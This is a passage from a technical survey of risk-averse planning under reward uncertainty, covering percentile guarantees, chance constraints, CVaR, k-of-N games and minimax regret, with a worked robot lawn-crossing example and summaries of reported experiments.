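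They also propose a heuristic that gives up the samples with the lowest optimal values and then looks for a robust policy for the rest. This is sensible if some samples are bad for every policy, but it ignores conflicts between the samples it keeps. Suppose there are three equally likely reward functions and the agent may give up one:

| Route | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 0 |
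| Second | 0 | 9 | 8 |

The heuristic drops r₃, which has the lowest optimal value, and the best mixture for r₁ and r₂ then guarantees about 4.7. Dropping r₁ instead would let the agent take the second route and guarantee 8.

The guarantee from a sampled program also tends to be too high, because the solver picks the policy that scores best on those samples. Mannor illustrates this bias with fair coins. Each has a true mean of ½, but the largest of several sample means is above ½ on average. A designer should therefore re-evaluate the chosen policy on fresh samples. Lobo and colleagues do this in their experiments, using one set of posterior samples for planning and another for testing.

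### When hedging lowers the guarantee

In finance, a risk measure is subadditive if the risk of a combined position is never greater than the sum of the separate risks. Value at risk is not subadditive. To see what this means for a policy, suppose the robot can choose between two shortcuts across lawns with different owners. The two owners' values of w are independent, and each has the two-point posterior. At 90% confidence, either shortcut alone guarantees 10.

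If the robot chooses between the lawns by a fair coin toss, its value is 10 with probability 0.81, when both owners are relaxed. It is −5 with probability 0.18, when exactly one of them minds, and −20 when both do. Since 0.81 is less than 0.9, the 90% guarantee is only −5. Under this criterion, the robot should therefore make all its trips across one lawn, even though splitting them between the two makes the worst outcome ten times less likely.

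Separate guarantees can't be added together either. If one robot crosses each lawn, each has a 90% guarantee of 10, but they have only an 81% chance of earning 20 between them. Their combined guarantee at 90% is −10. A company that certifies its robots one at a time could therefore greatly overstate the fleet's safety.

At 95% confidence, hedging helps because the coin toss guarantees −5 and a single shortcut only −20, although the road is still better than both. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz give an example in which randomising is necessary. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One is always free and the other always costs 2, and each is equally likely to be the free one. At 90% confidence the agent has to allow for both possibilities, so the total cost it can guarantee is 2/(1 − γ) if it always takes the same action and half that if it tosses a coin each time. At 50% confidence it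 can ignore one possibility and guarantee a cost of zero by always taking the action that is free under the other.

Mixing two policies can lower the guarantee, so the policies that meet a given guarantee may not form a convex set. A search that improves the policy in small steps can then get stuck at a local optimum, as can a search for the maximum regret. This problem does not arise in the Gaussian case when ε is at most 0.5. With two independent Gaussian lawns, splitting the trips raises the shortcuts' 90% guarantee from −4.5 to about −1.2.

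### Uncertain transitions

When the transition probabilities are uncertain too, Meraklı and Küçükyavuz's program contains products of action probabilities and state values, which make it nonconvex. If the policy must be deterministic, the action probabilities are 0 or 1 and linear constraints can replace the products exactly. They apply the program to supplying food and medicine during a slow disaster such as a drought, where randomised decisions may raise ethical concerns. The optimal ordering policy in this application is the one that needs the smallest budget to cover expected costs with a chosen probability.

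Delage and Mannor's method for uncertain transitions maximises an approximation to the policy's expected return over the posterior, obtained by expanding (I − γP)⁻¹ to second order around the mean transition matrix. For the machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks, with γ = 0.9 and a survival probability equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the expected value is 1.868 and the approximation gives 1.867. If the survival probability is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the approximation gives about 3.0 instead of 5.5, so the method needs a fairly narrow posterior.

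A policy's mean return is close to its percentile guarantee when the posterior is narrow, so maximising the mean approximately maximises the guarantee, even though ε does not appear in the approximation. By Chebyshev's inequality, a policy's guarantee at confidence 1 − ε is at most σ/√ε below its mean, where σ is the standard deviation of its return across models. As data accumulate, σ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a bound that fits this. The guarantee of the policy that maximises the mean is within an amount of order 1/√(εN*) of the best possible, where N* is the smallest number of observations for any state-action pair. Going from 95% to 99% confidence requires five times as many observations for the same bound. The approximate problem is not convex, but Mannor considered it tractable for about 1,000 states.

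Another approach is to choose a set of transition models that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − ε and then plan for the worst model in the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) does this with a confidence region built from an observation history. If the true model is in the set, the policy earns at least its worst-case value, so that value is a guarantee at confidence 1 − ε. This guarantee may be far below the best possible one, because the set has to give a valid bound for every policy at once.

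Lobo and colleagues give an example with a single transition that has three possible outcomes. Two give a reward of 0.25 and the third gives a reward of −1. The agent's posterior is based only on having observed the outcomes 10, 10 and 1 times, respectively. The 80% guarantee depends only on the probability of the bad outcome. A direct calculation gives a guarantee of about 0.15, while they report 0.17. Planning for the worst case over an 80% credible set guarantees only 0.025. That worst case gives the bad outcome a probability of 0.18, but the posterior chance that its probability is at least that high is only about 2%.

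Behzadian and colleagues reduce this loss by changing the shape of the set. They prove that the gap between the robust guarantee and the best percentile guarantee is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the set's largest span. The span is the most that switching between two models in the set can change the expected value of the next step. Width in directions that hardly affect the value therefore does little harm. Their algorithm allows less error in the probabilities of next states with unusually high or low values, and more elsewhere. It then scales the whole set until the set has the required probability.

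They measured how far each guarantee fell below the highest return under the average model, as a fraction of that return. At 95% confidence, reshaping the sets lowered this loss from 0.60 to 0.25 on a river-swimming problem and from 0.77 to 0.12 on a pole-balancing problem. On an inventory problem, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. The average improvement over five problems was a factor of 2.8.

Lobo and colleagues do without an explicit set. They change the usual recursion for values so that each step uses a percentile over the sampled transition models:

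v(s) = maxₐ VaR_α[ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) (r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′)) ]

Here VaR_α is the highest value that the expression meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. The reward may depend on the next state. With S states, setting α = ε/S makes the result a lower bound on the policy's true value in every state at once, with probability at least 1 − ε. For 50 states and 95% confidence, α is 0.001, so the agent needs thousands of samples to estimate the percentile at each step.

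The recursion can still be very cautious, because it allows for bad luck at every state at once. For example, suppose a policy collects 100 independent Gaussian rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of 10, so its 95% guarantee is about 16 below the mean. Adding up the 95% guarantees for the separate rewards gives a figure about 164 below the mean.

Even so, the method did well in Lobo and colleagues' tests. They scored each policy by the return it reached on 95% of the test models. On an inventory problem with 30 states, their method scored 458, compared with 370 for an ordinary credible set and 454 for one with an optimised shape. A competing method, Soft-Robust, did slightly better, with 461. On a pest-control problem with 50 states, their method scored −4,577, compared with −6,013 for the ordinary set and −5,408 for the optimised one. The differences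 on the river-swimming problem were small.

### Guarantees as constraints

A designer may want a high average and use the percentile only as a safety requirement. In a chance-constrained MDP, the agent maximises expected value subject to one or more chance constraints. Suppose the value of the robot's policy must be at least 0 with probability 0.95. Under the two-point posterior, this requires 4 − 24x ≥ 0, so the robot can cross with probability up to 1/6. Expected value rises with x, so it chooses x = 1/6, for an expected value of 4.5. If it maximised the 95% guarantee instead, it would stay on the road.

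The requirement is harder to enforce when the designer doesn't trust the shape of the posterior. A distributionally robust chance constraint has to hold for every distribution in some family. If the family contains all distributions with mean μ and covariance Σ, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality turns the constraint into

μ·f − √((1 − ε)/ε) · √(fᵀΣf) ≥ y

This has the same form as the Gaussian constraint, so the problem is still a second-order cone program, but the multiplier is larger. It is 3 instead of 1.28 at 90% confidence, and 4.36 instead of 1.64 at 95%. If the designer also knows that the distribution has a single peak, the constraint can be less strict and the problem is still a cone program.

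For the robot, the 95% requirement has these effects:

| Assumption about w | Largest allowed x | Expected value | Value if w = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point posterior | 0.17 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Gaussian with the same mean and variance | 0.34 | 5.0 | −4.1 |
| Any distribution with that mean and variance | 0.11 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

If the two-point posterior is correct, a robot using the Gaussian assumption breaks the requirement with probability 0.1, twice the allowed rate. The distributionally robust version meets the requirement but lowers expected value by about 0.2.

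The designer may know confidence regions instead of a mean and a variance. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the uncertainty by nested sets, each with its own confidence level. For example, the designer might be sure that w lies in [−3, 0] and at least 90% confident that it lies in [−0.2, 0]. The worst distribution for the shortcut then puts probability 0.9 on −0.2 and 0.1 on −3, which gives the shortcut an expected value of 5.2. A robot that maximises the worst expected value takes the shortcut, whereas a robot that plans for the worst reward in the outer set takes the road.

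Requiring each of several constraints to hold with 95% probability is weaker than requiring all of them to hold together with 95% probability. Suppose a robot crosses ten neighbours' lawns and each neighbour's outcome must stay above some minimum. If each constraint holds with 95% probability, the chance that all ten hold can be as low as 50%, or about 60% if the outcomes are independent.

A joint constraint at 95% requires all ten constraints to hold together with at least that probability. Dividing the allowed 5% failure probability among the neighbours is one safe way to enforce it. With 0.5% each, the Gaussian multiplier rises from 1.64 to 2.58, and the problem remains a cone program. This is more cautious than necessary if the same events tend to upset all the neighbours. Giving a larger share of the 5% to the riskiest lawns may allow a better policy, but choosing the shares and the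 policy together is not a convex problem in general.

Combining this division with distributional robustness more than triples the multiplier for each neighbour, from 4.36 to 14.1. Some distributionally robust joint constraints have cone formulations that need no division, but only when the uncertain quantities do not multiply the decision variables. That condition fails for r·f, where the unknown rewards multiply the occupancy frequencies.

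## Conditional value at risk and other averages over percentiles

The percentile criterion ignores how badly a policy performs on the worst small fraction of the reward posterior. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α scores a policy by its average value over the worst fraction α of the posterior. At α = 1 it equals the expected value, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the policy's value under its worst reward function.

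In the crossing example with α = 0.2, the worst fifth of the posterior contains all of the probability on w = −3, which is 0.1, and another 0.1 from w = 0. The shortcut's CVaR is therefore (0.1 · (−20) + 0.1 · 10) / 0.2 = −5. The road is worth 4 in every case, so the robot takes the road. If the robot crosses with probability x and α is at least 0.1, its CVaR is

4 + (6 − 3/α)x

The coefficient of x is negative for α below 0.5 and positive above it, so the robot switches to the shortcut only when α exceeds 0.5.

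CVaR changes gradually with the probability of a bad case, whereas a percentile guarantee can change abruptly. Raising the probability of w = −3 from 0.1 to 0.101 only lowers the shortcut's CVaR at α = 0.2 from −5 to −5.15. CVaR also depends on how severe the bad case is. Replacing w = −3 with w = −3,000 at the original probability of 0.1 would lower the CVaR to −14,990.

### From a tail average to a linear program

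For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average of all values at or below the α-percentile. Brown and colleagues point out that this definition does not work for the finite lists of samples that usually represent a reward posterior. In the crossing example, the 20th percentile of the shortcut's value is 10 and no outcome is higher, so the definition gives the overall average of 7 instead of −5.

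They use a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev that works for any distribution. If X is the policy's value and (z)₊ means the larger of z and 0, then

CVaR_α(X) = max over σ of [ σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / α ]

This is because X falls short of any target σ by (σ − X)₊, so X is always at least σ − (σ − X)₊. Averaging both sides over the worst fraction α of the posterior turns the left side into CVaR. The shortfalls in that fraction cannot add up to more than the shortfalls in the whole posterior, so their average is at most E[(σ − X)₊]/α. CVaR is therefore at least σ − E[(σ − X)₊]/α for every σ.

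The bound is exact when σ is the α-percentile, because then no value in the worst fraction α is above σ and no value outside it is below σ. For the shortcut at α = 0.2, the best target is σ = 10. The policy's value falls 30 short of this target with probability 0.1, so the bound is 10 − (0.1 × 30)/0.2 = −5.

With sampled reward functions r₁, …, r_N that have probabilities p₁, …, p_N, the agent can choose the policy and the target together in one linear program:

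maximise σ − (1/α) Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ over f in F, σ and u₁, …, u_N, subject to uᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢ·f and uᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

At the solution, uᵢ is the policy's shortfall under rᵢ. Each sample adds one variable and two inequalities to the ordinary planning problem, and linear programs are solvable in polynomial time. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

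The percentile program is similar, with y in place of σ, but it has a binary variable for each sample that records whether the policy misses y. Missing by 1 counts the same as missing by 1,000, so the agent benefits from concentrating its failures in a few samples and has to find the best ones to give up. In the CVaR program the penalty is proportional to the size of the miss, and the agent has no such combinatorial choice. For example, in the vertex-cover construction used to prove the percentile problem NP-hard, a good policy under that criterion picks as few distinct nodes as possible. CVaR at level k/n depends on how often the policy picks its k most frequent nodes, so the best policy under CVaR spreads its picks as evenly as it can, and a linear program can find it.

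The CVaR objective is concave in f, so a mixture of two policies has a CVaR at least as high as the average of their separate CVaRs with the same weights. In the earlier example of two lawns whose owners have independent preferences, splitting trips between the lawns lowers the 90% guarantee from 10 to −5. It raises the CVaR at α = 0.1 from −20 to −6.5, because both owners mind the grass in only 1% of cases.

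### Averaging the worst regrets

The agent can also apply CVaR to regret. In this case the tail contains the highest regrets, and the agent minimises their average. It first solves an ordinary MDP for each sample to find V*(rᵢ), then solves the linear program

minimise σ + (1/α) Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ, subject to uᵢ ≥ V*(rᵢ) − rᵢ·f − σ, uᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and f in F.

If the robot crosses with probability x, its regret is 6(1 − x) with probability 0.9 and 24x with probability 0.1. At α = 0.2 and x below 0.2, the regret for w = 0 is larger and fills the whole tail, so the tail average is 6(1 − x). For x above 0.2, each case makes up half the tail and the average is 3 + 9x. The tail average is lowest at x = 0.2, where it is 4.8. A robot that maximises the CVaR of its value at the same level never crosses.

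CVaR of value and CVaR of regret can differ more when some reward function is bad for every policy. Suppose the user who hates the robot's noise, and for whom both routes go badly, has probability 0.1, taken from the probability of w = 0. At α = 0.1, the tail of the robot's value consists entirely of this case, so CVaR of value chooses the shortcut, as maximin does. CVaR of regret keeps the robot at x = 0.2, as minimax regret does. At α = 1, the two versions always agree because a policy's expected regret is a constant minus its expected value.

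Brown and colleagues measure a policy's regret against a demonstrator instead of against the best policy for each reward. This regret doesn't require V*(rᵢ), and it can be negative if the agent does better than the demonstrator. They tested it on a small grid of red and white cells with unknown penalties, where the demonstrator had visited only white cells. Maximising the CVaR of value over the worst 5% of 2,000 posterior samples led the agent to take a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells also had high penalties in some of those samples, which made a long detour risky too. With regret measured against the demonstrator, the agent avoided red completely, because entering a red cell would make it do much worse than the demonstrator in any sample where red had a high penalty.

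### Blending the mean with the tail

CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. At α = 0.1, a route worth 4 if w = −3 and 50 if w = 0 would score the same as the road. Brown and colleagues warn that a car that optimises only for rare bad cases might never merge onto a busy highway. They therefore maximise a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR:

λ E[r·f] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α(r·f)

The mean is linear in f, so only the objective of the linear program changes. At α = 0.2 the robot's score is 4 + (12λ − 9)x, so the robot takes the shortcut when λ exceeds 0.75.

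Brown and colleagues tested this on a machine with four stages of wear. Leaving old parts in place had a low average cost, but the cost had a long tail that grew as the machine aged. They drew 2,000 reward functions and computed CVaR over the worst 1%. The agent never replaced anything with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes did so in the two stages before. The intermediate policies gave up a little expected value for a large improvement in the tail. Unlike in the crossing example, randomising helped, probably because the costs of the two actions were uncertain for separate reasons and a mixture is less exposed to either source of uncertainty.

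The linear program requires known transition probabilities and a finite list of states. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, drop both requirements by improving a policy in small steps. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, repeats four operations:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score every trajectory under each sampled reward function to estimate the policy's value vᵢ under rᵢ.
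3. Find the best target σ in the formula for CVaR. The formula is piecewise linear in σ, so it is enough to try v₁, …, v_N.
4. Change the policy slightly to raise a weighted sum of its values, where the weight on rᵢ is pᵢ(λ + (1 − λ)/α) if vᵢ ≤ σ and pᵢλ otherwise.

Only the scoring work grows with the number of reward functions, so the agent needs no more experience in the environment than an ordinary learner.

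The weights in the last operation include the full probability of the reward function at σ, even if only part of it belongs to the tail. The error is small when there are many samples with small probabilities, but with few samples it can make the algorithm move in the wrong direction. In the crossing example with α = 0.2 and λ = 0, the weights are 0.5 for w = −3 and 4.5 for w = 0. The weighted sum rises by 4.5 · 6 − 0.5 · 24 = 15 per unit of x, so the algorithm would move towards the shortcut, even though the true CVaR falls by 9 per unit of x.

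One of Javed and colleagues' tests is much like the crossing example. A simulated robot could reach its goal through a gray region, which they compare to grass that might hide mud or holes. Entering the region gave an average reward of 5 but carried a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. With λ near 1 the robot drove straight through, and with λ near 0 it took a longer path around almost all of the region. The policy for λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one for λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect that the jump in the weights at σ makes learning unstable when λ is close to zero.

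In imitation learning, the posterior comes from demonstrations or comparisons that often have several plausible explanations. Javed and colleagues gave a simulated robot three pairwise comparisons between demonstrations, intended to teach it to collect trash and avoid a gray border. The preferred demonstrations also tended to stay in the white interior, so the comparisons left it unclear whether being there was valuable in itself. An agent that optimised the posterior's mean reward collected an average of 1.6 pieces of trash per episode and spent 1.2 steps in the border. With the same posterior and α = 0.05, PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces and spent 0.1 steps there. Many of the sampled reward functions penalised the white area, so staying inside was not enough to do well in the tail. The comparison somewhat favours PG-BROIL, because Javed and colleagues report its result for the best value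 of λ, 0.8.

### Weighting every percentile

Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, place CVaR in a larger family of criteria. For a given policy, sort the posterior from the worst reward function to the best, and let q(η) be the policy's value at fraction η of the way up. A percentile measure assigns weights to these fractions, and the policy's score is the weighted average of q(η). Several familiar criteria differ only in their weights:

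| Weights | Criterion | Shortcut | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | Expected value | 7 | 4 |
| All at the bottom | Worst case | −20 | 4 |
| All at the 20th percentile | 80% guarantee | 10 | 4 |
| Equal on the bottom 20%, none above | CVaR at α = 0.2 | −5 | 4 |

Of these, only the percentile guarantee is hard to optimise. It is also the only one whose weights increase anywhere, because it puts all the weight on the chosen percentile and none below it. Chen and Bowling prove that if only the rewards are uncertain and the weights never increase with η, an algorithm can approximate the best policy in polynomial time, provided that the weights are smooth apart from a limited number of jumps. They conjecture that some form of this condition is also necessary.

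If the weights never increase from the worst percentile to the best, the weighted average is a blend of CVaRs at different levels. For example, the weighted sum of the mean and CVaR puts a weight of λ + (1 − λ)/α on the bottom fraction α and a weight of λ on the rest. Each CVaR is concave in f, so the blend is concave too, and every local optimum is global. With a finite list of samples and finitely many levels, the agent can extend the CVaR linear program by adding one target σ per level.

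### The k-of-N game

Chen and Bowling's own method uses a particular set of weights that they call k-of-N measures. Draw N reward functions from the posterior, evaluate the policy under each, and average the k lowest values. The policy's score is the expected result of this procedure. A reward function at fraction η is among the k worst if fewer than k of the other N − 1 draws are below it, so the weight at η is

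g(η) = (N/k) · P(fewer than k of N − 1 draws fall below η)

With k = N = 1, the weights are equal, so the score is the expected value. With k = 1 and a large N, nearly all the weight is on the lowest percentiles. As N grows with k/N fixed, the weights approach those of CVaR at level k/N. The shortcut scores about −2.3 under 1-of-5 and −4.96 under 10-of-50, compared with −5 under CVaR at α = 0.2.

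Finding the best policy for these weights is equivalent to solving a zero-sum game. Chance draws N reward functions, an adversary sees them and selects k, and chance picks one of the k. The agent then acts without knowing any of these choices. The adversary's best reply is to select the k reward functions worst for the agent's policy, so an equilibrium policy has the highest possible k-of-N score.

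The adversary needs a reply to every possible set of N reward functions, and there are usually infinitely many sets. Chen and Bowling avoid listing them by using counterfactual regret minimisation with a best response, an algorithm from computer poker research. In each round, the algorithm draws N fresh reward functions, evaluates the current policy under them and picks one of the k worst at random. For each action at each decision point, it calculates how much better the action would have done than the current policy and adds the difference to a running total. The next policy chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. These totals are the cumulative regret of online learning, which differs from the regret V*(r) − r·f.

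Suppose the robot starts with x = 0.5 in a 1-of-5 game and one of the five draws is w = −3. Under that reward, the policy is worth −8, the shortcut −20 and the road 4. The totals become −12 for the shortcut and 12 for the road, so the robot takes the road in the next round. Later draws in which all five users are relaxed will raise the shortcut's total, but on average not by enough to offset the losses.

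If the algorithm stops at a random round between 1 and T, its current policy is within ε of the best k-of-N score with probability at least 1 − p, where

T = (1 + 2/√p)² · 16D²I²A / (p²ε²)

Here D is the largest possible difference in total reward, I is the number of decision points and A is the number of actions. The bound does not depend on the number of possible reward functions, so it holds even though the set of replies is infinite. With 27 decision points, three actions, p = 0.1 and an error of a tenth of D, it requires about 19 billion rounds. The bound proves that the running time is polynomial, but it is less useful for deciding when to stop.

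If the rewards are uncertain but the transitions are known, each combination of state and time step is one decision point. If the transitions are uncertain too, the agent can learn from its past which transition model is correct, so each possible history becomes a separate decision point. The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the process. Chen and Bowling argue that the approach is still practical for problems such as sequential medical treatment, which often involve only two or three decisions.

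Their experiment was a simplified model of diabetes management with both kinds of uncertainty. A patient chose one of three insulin doses at each of three meals, and the state was one of nine combinations of blood glucose and meal size. The model had 6,813 decision points, compared with 27 if the transitions had been known. Medium glucose had an average reward of 6. Low and high glucose both averaged 5, but the reward for low glucose was more uncertain. A multiplier between 1 and 5, drawn once per patient, made some patients' responses to insulin much less predictable than others'.

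Chen and Bowling computed policies for 1-of-1, 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 and tested them on more than 10,000 sampled patients. They also tested the best policy for a single average patient, which did worse than the 1-of-1 policy at almost every percentile. Both risk-averse policies, 1-of-5 and 10-of-50, did better than 1-of-1 at the low percentiles. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than 1-of-5 in the bottom 20% but worse at the high percentiles, because 1-of-5 still has a weight of 0.31 at the median, whereas 10-of-50 has almost none.

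### Caution from a neural-network ensemble

Chen and Bowling assume that the posterior is given. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) approximate it by training many neural networks to predict rewards from the same data. Each network starts from different random parameters and is trained on the data in a different order. Their predictions tend to be similar on familiar inputs and differ on new ones, so each network can serve as a sample from an approximate posterior. The agent then runs the k-of-N algorithm on these samples. The designers never label any action or state as safe, and the agent receives no rewards after training.

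In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' simplest task, the agent sees one of 60,000 images of handwritten digits and chooses among eleven actions. Ten are digit labels, which give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which one can think of as asking for help, always gives 0.25. The researchers then showed the trained agent pictures of clothing and letters, for which no digit label is right.

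A calculation shows why k-of-N leads the agent to ask for help. Suppose a fraction q of the networks predict a reward of 1 for some label and the others predict 0. The label's expected reward is q, so an agent that averages the predictions chooses the label over asking for help if q is above 0.25. Under 1-of-20, the label's score is q²⁰, since all 20 sampled networks must predict 1, and this exceeds 0.25 only if q is above about 0.93.

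When Mohammedalamen and colleagues computed a policy for one image at a time, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters. This was 46 and 69 times as often as agents that each relied on a single network. Many of the letters it labeled resembled digits, such as "o" and "s". On familiar digits, the robust agents asked for help less than 2% of the time, and every agent's accuracy was between 96.9% and 99.4%.

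The agent was much less cautious when it had to choose one policy for the whole collection of images. The 1-of-20 agent then asked for help on only 29% of the clothing images, and rates on the letters were between 3% and 6%. A network that predicts a low reward for the chosen label on one image may predict a high reward on another, so the errors partly cancel in the total. A designer therefore has to choose whether to take the tail over the policy's total value or over each decision separately. CVaR of r·f uses the total, which may not be cautious enough if a single mistake could be serious.

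A harder task has no action that is always safe. A correct label a, from 0 to 9, earns a reward of a + 1, and a wrong one brings a penalty of (a + 2)/9. If all digits are equally likely, choosing any fixed label gives an average reward of −0.1, but higher labels have larger rewards and penalties. On unfamiliar images, the more risk-averse agents chose lower labels on average. In another version, the agent could ask for help only when a signal in the input showed that help was available. Robust agents often asked when help was available and never when it was not.

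These results depend on the networks having learned enough from the training data. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, a lower k no longer made the agent more cautious. The networks had not learned that asking for help gives a small but reliable reward. With 10% of the data, the link between k and caution was even stronger than with the full set.

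Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tested sequences of decisions with a simulated car on a two-lane road. Obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, but also on it during the test. Agents that were not risk-averse drove at full speed almost all the time, while the robust ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the networks had generalised the penalty for hitting obstacles beside the road to obstacles on the road, and k-of-N gave those networks more influence. To cover this task, they extended the convergence proof to processes with no fixed end, though only for known transitions. Their implementation stores a separate entry for every state, so larger problems would need further approximation.

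### Uncertain transitions and thin tails

The CVaR linear program relies on a policy having the same occupancy frequencies under every sample, which is no longer true if the transitions are uncertain. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that optimising the weighted sum of mean and CVaR, which they call the soft-robust objective, is then NP-hard even if the rewards are known. Their proof puts all the weight on the mean, so the hardness comes from the uncertain transitions and remains for a risk-neutral agent. Chen and Bowling's polynomial bound does not contradict this, because it applies only to a fixed horizon.

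For small problems, Lobo and colleagues use a mixed-integer program to find the best deterministic policy. For larger ones, they use an approximation that lets the worst weighting of the samples differ from state to state. This approximation can be solved by recursion but is more pessimistic. In a pest-control problem with 51 states and 100 posterior samples, the policy for the average transition model had the highest mean return but a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. The soft-robust methods gave better combinations of mean and tail performance than earlier robust methods.

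A small α also leaves few samples in the tail. The worst 1% of Brown and colleagues' 2,000 samples contains only 20. If a policy's value is normally distributed across the posterior, estimating its mean to within 0.05 standard deviations with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 samples, while estimating its CVaR at α = 0.01 equally well takes about 32,000.

Rare disasters make the problem worse. Suppose a policy is worth −1,000 under one reward function in a thousand and 0 under the rest, so that its CVaR at α = 0.01 is −100. A sample of 2,000 reward functions will contain two disasters on average. About 14% of the time it will contain none, and the estimated CVaR will be 0. Another 14% of the time it will contain at least four, and the estimate will be −200 or lower. An agent that optimises over such a sample will also tend to favour policies whose disasters are missing from it.

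Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, give ease of estimation as a reason to prefer the percentile criterion to CVaR. They simulated an agent choosing between two actions with fat-tailed rewards, where one action was better by a known amount and the agent had 1,000 samples of each. The agent identified the better action more reliably from the 10th percentile than from CVaR, and the gap widened as the tails became fatter. However, the percentile is easier to estimate because it leaves out the extreme outcomes, which are the reason for using CVaR.

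### When the posterior is wrong

More samples do not help if the posterior is wrong. If the probability of w = −3 is p, the robot takes the shortcut only when α exceeds 5p. A designer who sets α = 0.6 and believes that p is 0.1 will therefore send the robot on the shortcut over the grass, even though the road would be better if p were really 0.15. A reward function that the posterior leaves out does not affect the robot's choice at any α.

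Ruan and colleagues respond by planning for every reward distribution within a Wasserstein distance θ of a reference distribution. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If distances are Euclidean, moving the reward vector by θ on average can lower a policy's mean value by at most θ‖f‖, so the worst-case mean is the reference mean minus θ‖f‖. This penalty has the same form as the one for a worst case over a ball of rewards.

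The effect on a percentile guarantee is much larger. In the earlier Gaussian approximation, the shortcut's value has a standard deviation of 9 and its 90% guarantee is about −4.5. If the distribution can shift by an average of a tenth of a standard deviation, the mean falls by at most 0.9, but the 90% guarantee can fall to about −17.7 because an adversary can concentrate the whole shift on outcomes just above the cut-off. CVaR at α = 0.1 can fall from about −8.8 to −17.8, so the two measures are almost equal with this much ambiguity.

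Ruan and colleagues prove that for Gaussian and similarly shaped reference distributions, the worst-case guarantee equals an ordinary guarantee at a stricter level of confidence. In this example, a 90% guarantee under ambiguity is the same as a 99.7% guarantee under the reference distribution. Their return-risk model combines the worst-case mean and the worst-case percentile in one objective:

μ·f − λθ‖f‖ − (1 − λ)z√(fᵀΣf)

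Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference distribution, and z is the multiplier for the stricter confidence level. If the original confidence level is above 50%, this is a second-order cone program, like the Gaussian percentile problem.

Ruan and colleagues report that the return-risk model did better in their experiments than Brown and colleagues' method on both average value and the 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles. The return-risk model optimises those percentiles, whereas Brown and colleagues' method optimises CVaR, so the results do not show which is better at avoiding the most extreme losses. The designer still has to choose θ, and each value corresponds to a particular stricter confidence level. For the percentile part of the model, distrusting the posterior therefore leads to the same policies as being more averse to risk.

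## How the set-based and probability-based criteria are related

Maximin and minimax regret require only a set of feasible rewards, while expected value, CVaR and the percentile criterion require a reward posterior. All of these except the percentile criterion amount to a worst case over some set of priors, and they differ mainly in the size of that set.

### Minimax regret as a value of information

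An agent with a prior β over the feasible set can earn at most V*(r̄) on average, where r̄ is the mean reward under β. If someone told it the true reward before it chose a policy, it would earn E_β[V*(r)] on average. The difference,

EVPI(β) = E_β[V*(r)] − V*(r̄)

is the expected value of perfect information, the most that a risk-neutral agent should pay to learn the reward. It is never negative, because V* is convex. Under the robot's two-point posterior it is 9.4 − 7 = 2.4.

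Minimax regret equals the largest EVPI that any prior on the feasible set R can produce. To see why, fix a policy f. Its largest regret over R equals its largest expected regret over all priors on R, because an average cannot exceed the largest regret and a prior may put all its weight on the worst reward. So

MMR = min over f in F of max over β of E_β[V*(r) − r·f]

Expected regret is linear in f and linear in β. A policy's regret is largest at a corner of the polytope R, so the adversary needs only priors over finitely many corners. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then lets the minimum and the maximum change places:

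MMR = max over β of ( E_β[V*(r)] − max over f in F of r̄·f ) = max over β of EVPI(β)

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves the same equality for agents that know the reward function but have to learn the transition probabilities as they act. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) describes the right-hand side as a game in which the environment picks the hardest prior and the agent then picks its best policy for that prior.

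In the crossing example, let p be the prior probability of w = −3. A robot that learns w earns 10 − 6p on average, and one that doesn't earns the larger of 10 − 30p and 4. The difference rises as 24p until p = 0.2, where the two routes tie, and then falls as 6 − 6p. Its peak, 8.8 − 4 = 4.8, is the minimax regret, and the prior with p = 0.2 is the least favourable one.

Under minimax regret, the adversary needs a prior over rewards, because if it had to commit to a single reward first, the agent would choose the best policy for that reward and have no regret. Under maximin with a convex feasible set, a single reward is enough, because a policy's average value under a prior equals its value at the mean reward, which is also in the set.

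The least favourable prior does not determine the policy by itself. At p = 0.2 every mixture of the two routes has the same expected value, so a solver given only this prior might return the shortcut, whose maximum regret is 24. Only the mixture x = 0.2 also has equal regret at both ends of the interval. When the gate to the lawn opened, the robot's probability of taking the shortcut rose from 0.2 to about 0.87, but the least favourable prior stayed at p = 0.2.

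### CVaR as a worst case over reweighted posteriors

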